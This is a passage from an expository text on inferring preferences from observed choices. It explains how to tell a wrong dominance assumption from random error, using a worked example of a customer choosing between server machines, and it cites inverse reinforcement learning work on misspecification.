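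The same problem affects tests of the dominance relation. Someone who always takes $5 over $10 may prefer more money but always choose wrongly. No data can count against the assumed relation unless the analyst restricts the errors, for example by assuming that the chooser picks the better option more than half the time.

Such limits can also be wrong. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and an error like that doesn't average out. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives exact conditions for how far a demonstrator can depart from each standard model of behaviour before the inferred reward goes wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the analyst may also be wrong about which options the chooser had,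 an error that Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied in 2021. A shopper who seems to have taken a dominated option may never have seen the better one.

### Telling a wrong assumption from noise

Suppose the analyst is willing to assume that the chooser errs less than half the time on every pair. A wrong dominance fact and ordinary noise then leave different patterns in the data, and the analyst can look for them as follows:

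1. For each dominance pair, count how often the chooser took the dominated option when both were on the menu.
2. Look for pairs with unusually many violations, and for a feature they share.
3. Collect more choices on those pairs, and check whether the dominated option still wins at least half the time.
4. Remove the suspect pairs from the relation, and test the reduced relation on new choices from all the menus.

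Say a customer chooses 20 times from each of ten pairs of machines, and one machine in each pair dominates the other. Across eight of the pairs, the customer picks the dominated machine in 16 of 160 choices. In each of the other two pairs, where the machines differ only in storage beyond 3 units, the customer picks it 13 times out of 20. If the error rate were 21% in all ten pairs, the chance of 13 or more errors in a given pair would be less than 1 in 30,000.

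This shows that the violations are concentrated, but not that the relation is wrong. People make more mistakes when options are nearly equal, so some pairs should have more violations than others. A better test is whether people choose the dominated machine more than half the time. If a chooser were indifferent in these two pairs, there would be about a 4% chance of their choosing the dominated machine at least 26 times out of 40. The analyst also picked these pairs because they looked bad, so the 40 choices are weak evidence. If the dominated machine then wins 124 of 200 new choices, noise of the assumed kind is no longer a plausible explanation, because an indifferent chooser would choose it that often less than once in 1,000 tries.

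The new share also hints at the cause. A share close to one half suggests that the extra storage is useless to the customer, while a share well above one half suggests that the customer wants to avoid the storage. The analyst can then change the circumstances to test the cause. If the customer takes the larger machine once the provider offers to remove unwanted storage for free, the problem was the cost of keeping it. If a guest takes the largest slice when alone, the guest was being polite before. If a firm accepts a new option when its rival can't see it, the firm was worried about the rival.

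Some wrong dominance facts show up only through chains. To find them, the analyst can let the integer program that finds the fewest statements to withdraw consider dominance facts as well as choices. The two server choices are too few to identify the error this way, since withdrawing any one choice or fact resolves the conflict. But if 30 conflicts have no choice in common and all disappear when the analyst stops assuming that a fourth unit of storage is good, a wrong assumption is a much more likely explanation than 30 separate mistakes.

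The dominance relation has to stay transitive when the analyst removes pairs. If 5 units of storage still dominate 4, and 4 dominate 3, then 5 must dominate 3. To drop that last comparison, the analyst also has to drop one of the other two.

The final test needs new data because the analyst used the old data to choose which pairs to remove, and removing enough pairs will always make the old data pass. A relation with fewer strict comparisons is also easier to satisfy by chance, so the analyst should check how often random choosers pass the reduced test.

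People who keep choosing the dominated option may still be making a systematic mistake. The analyst can point out the better option, let them choose again, and trust the second choice more than the first. Trusting the second choice more is also a normative assumption, and that choice can depend on how the analyst makes the case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.
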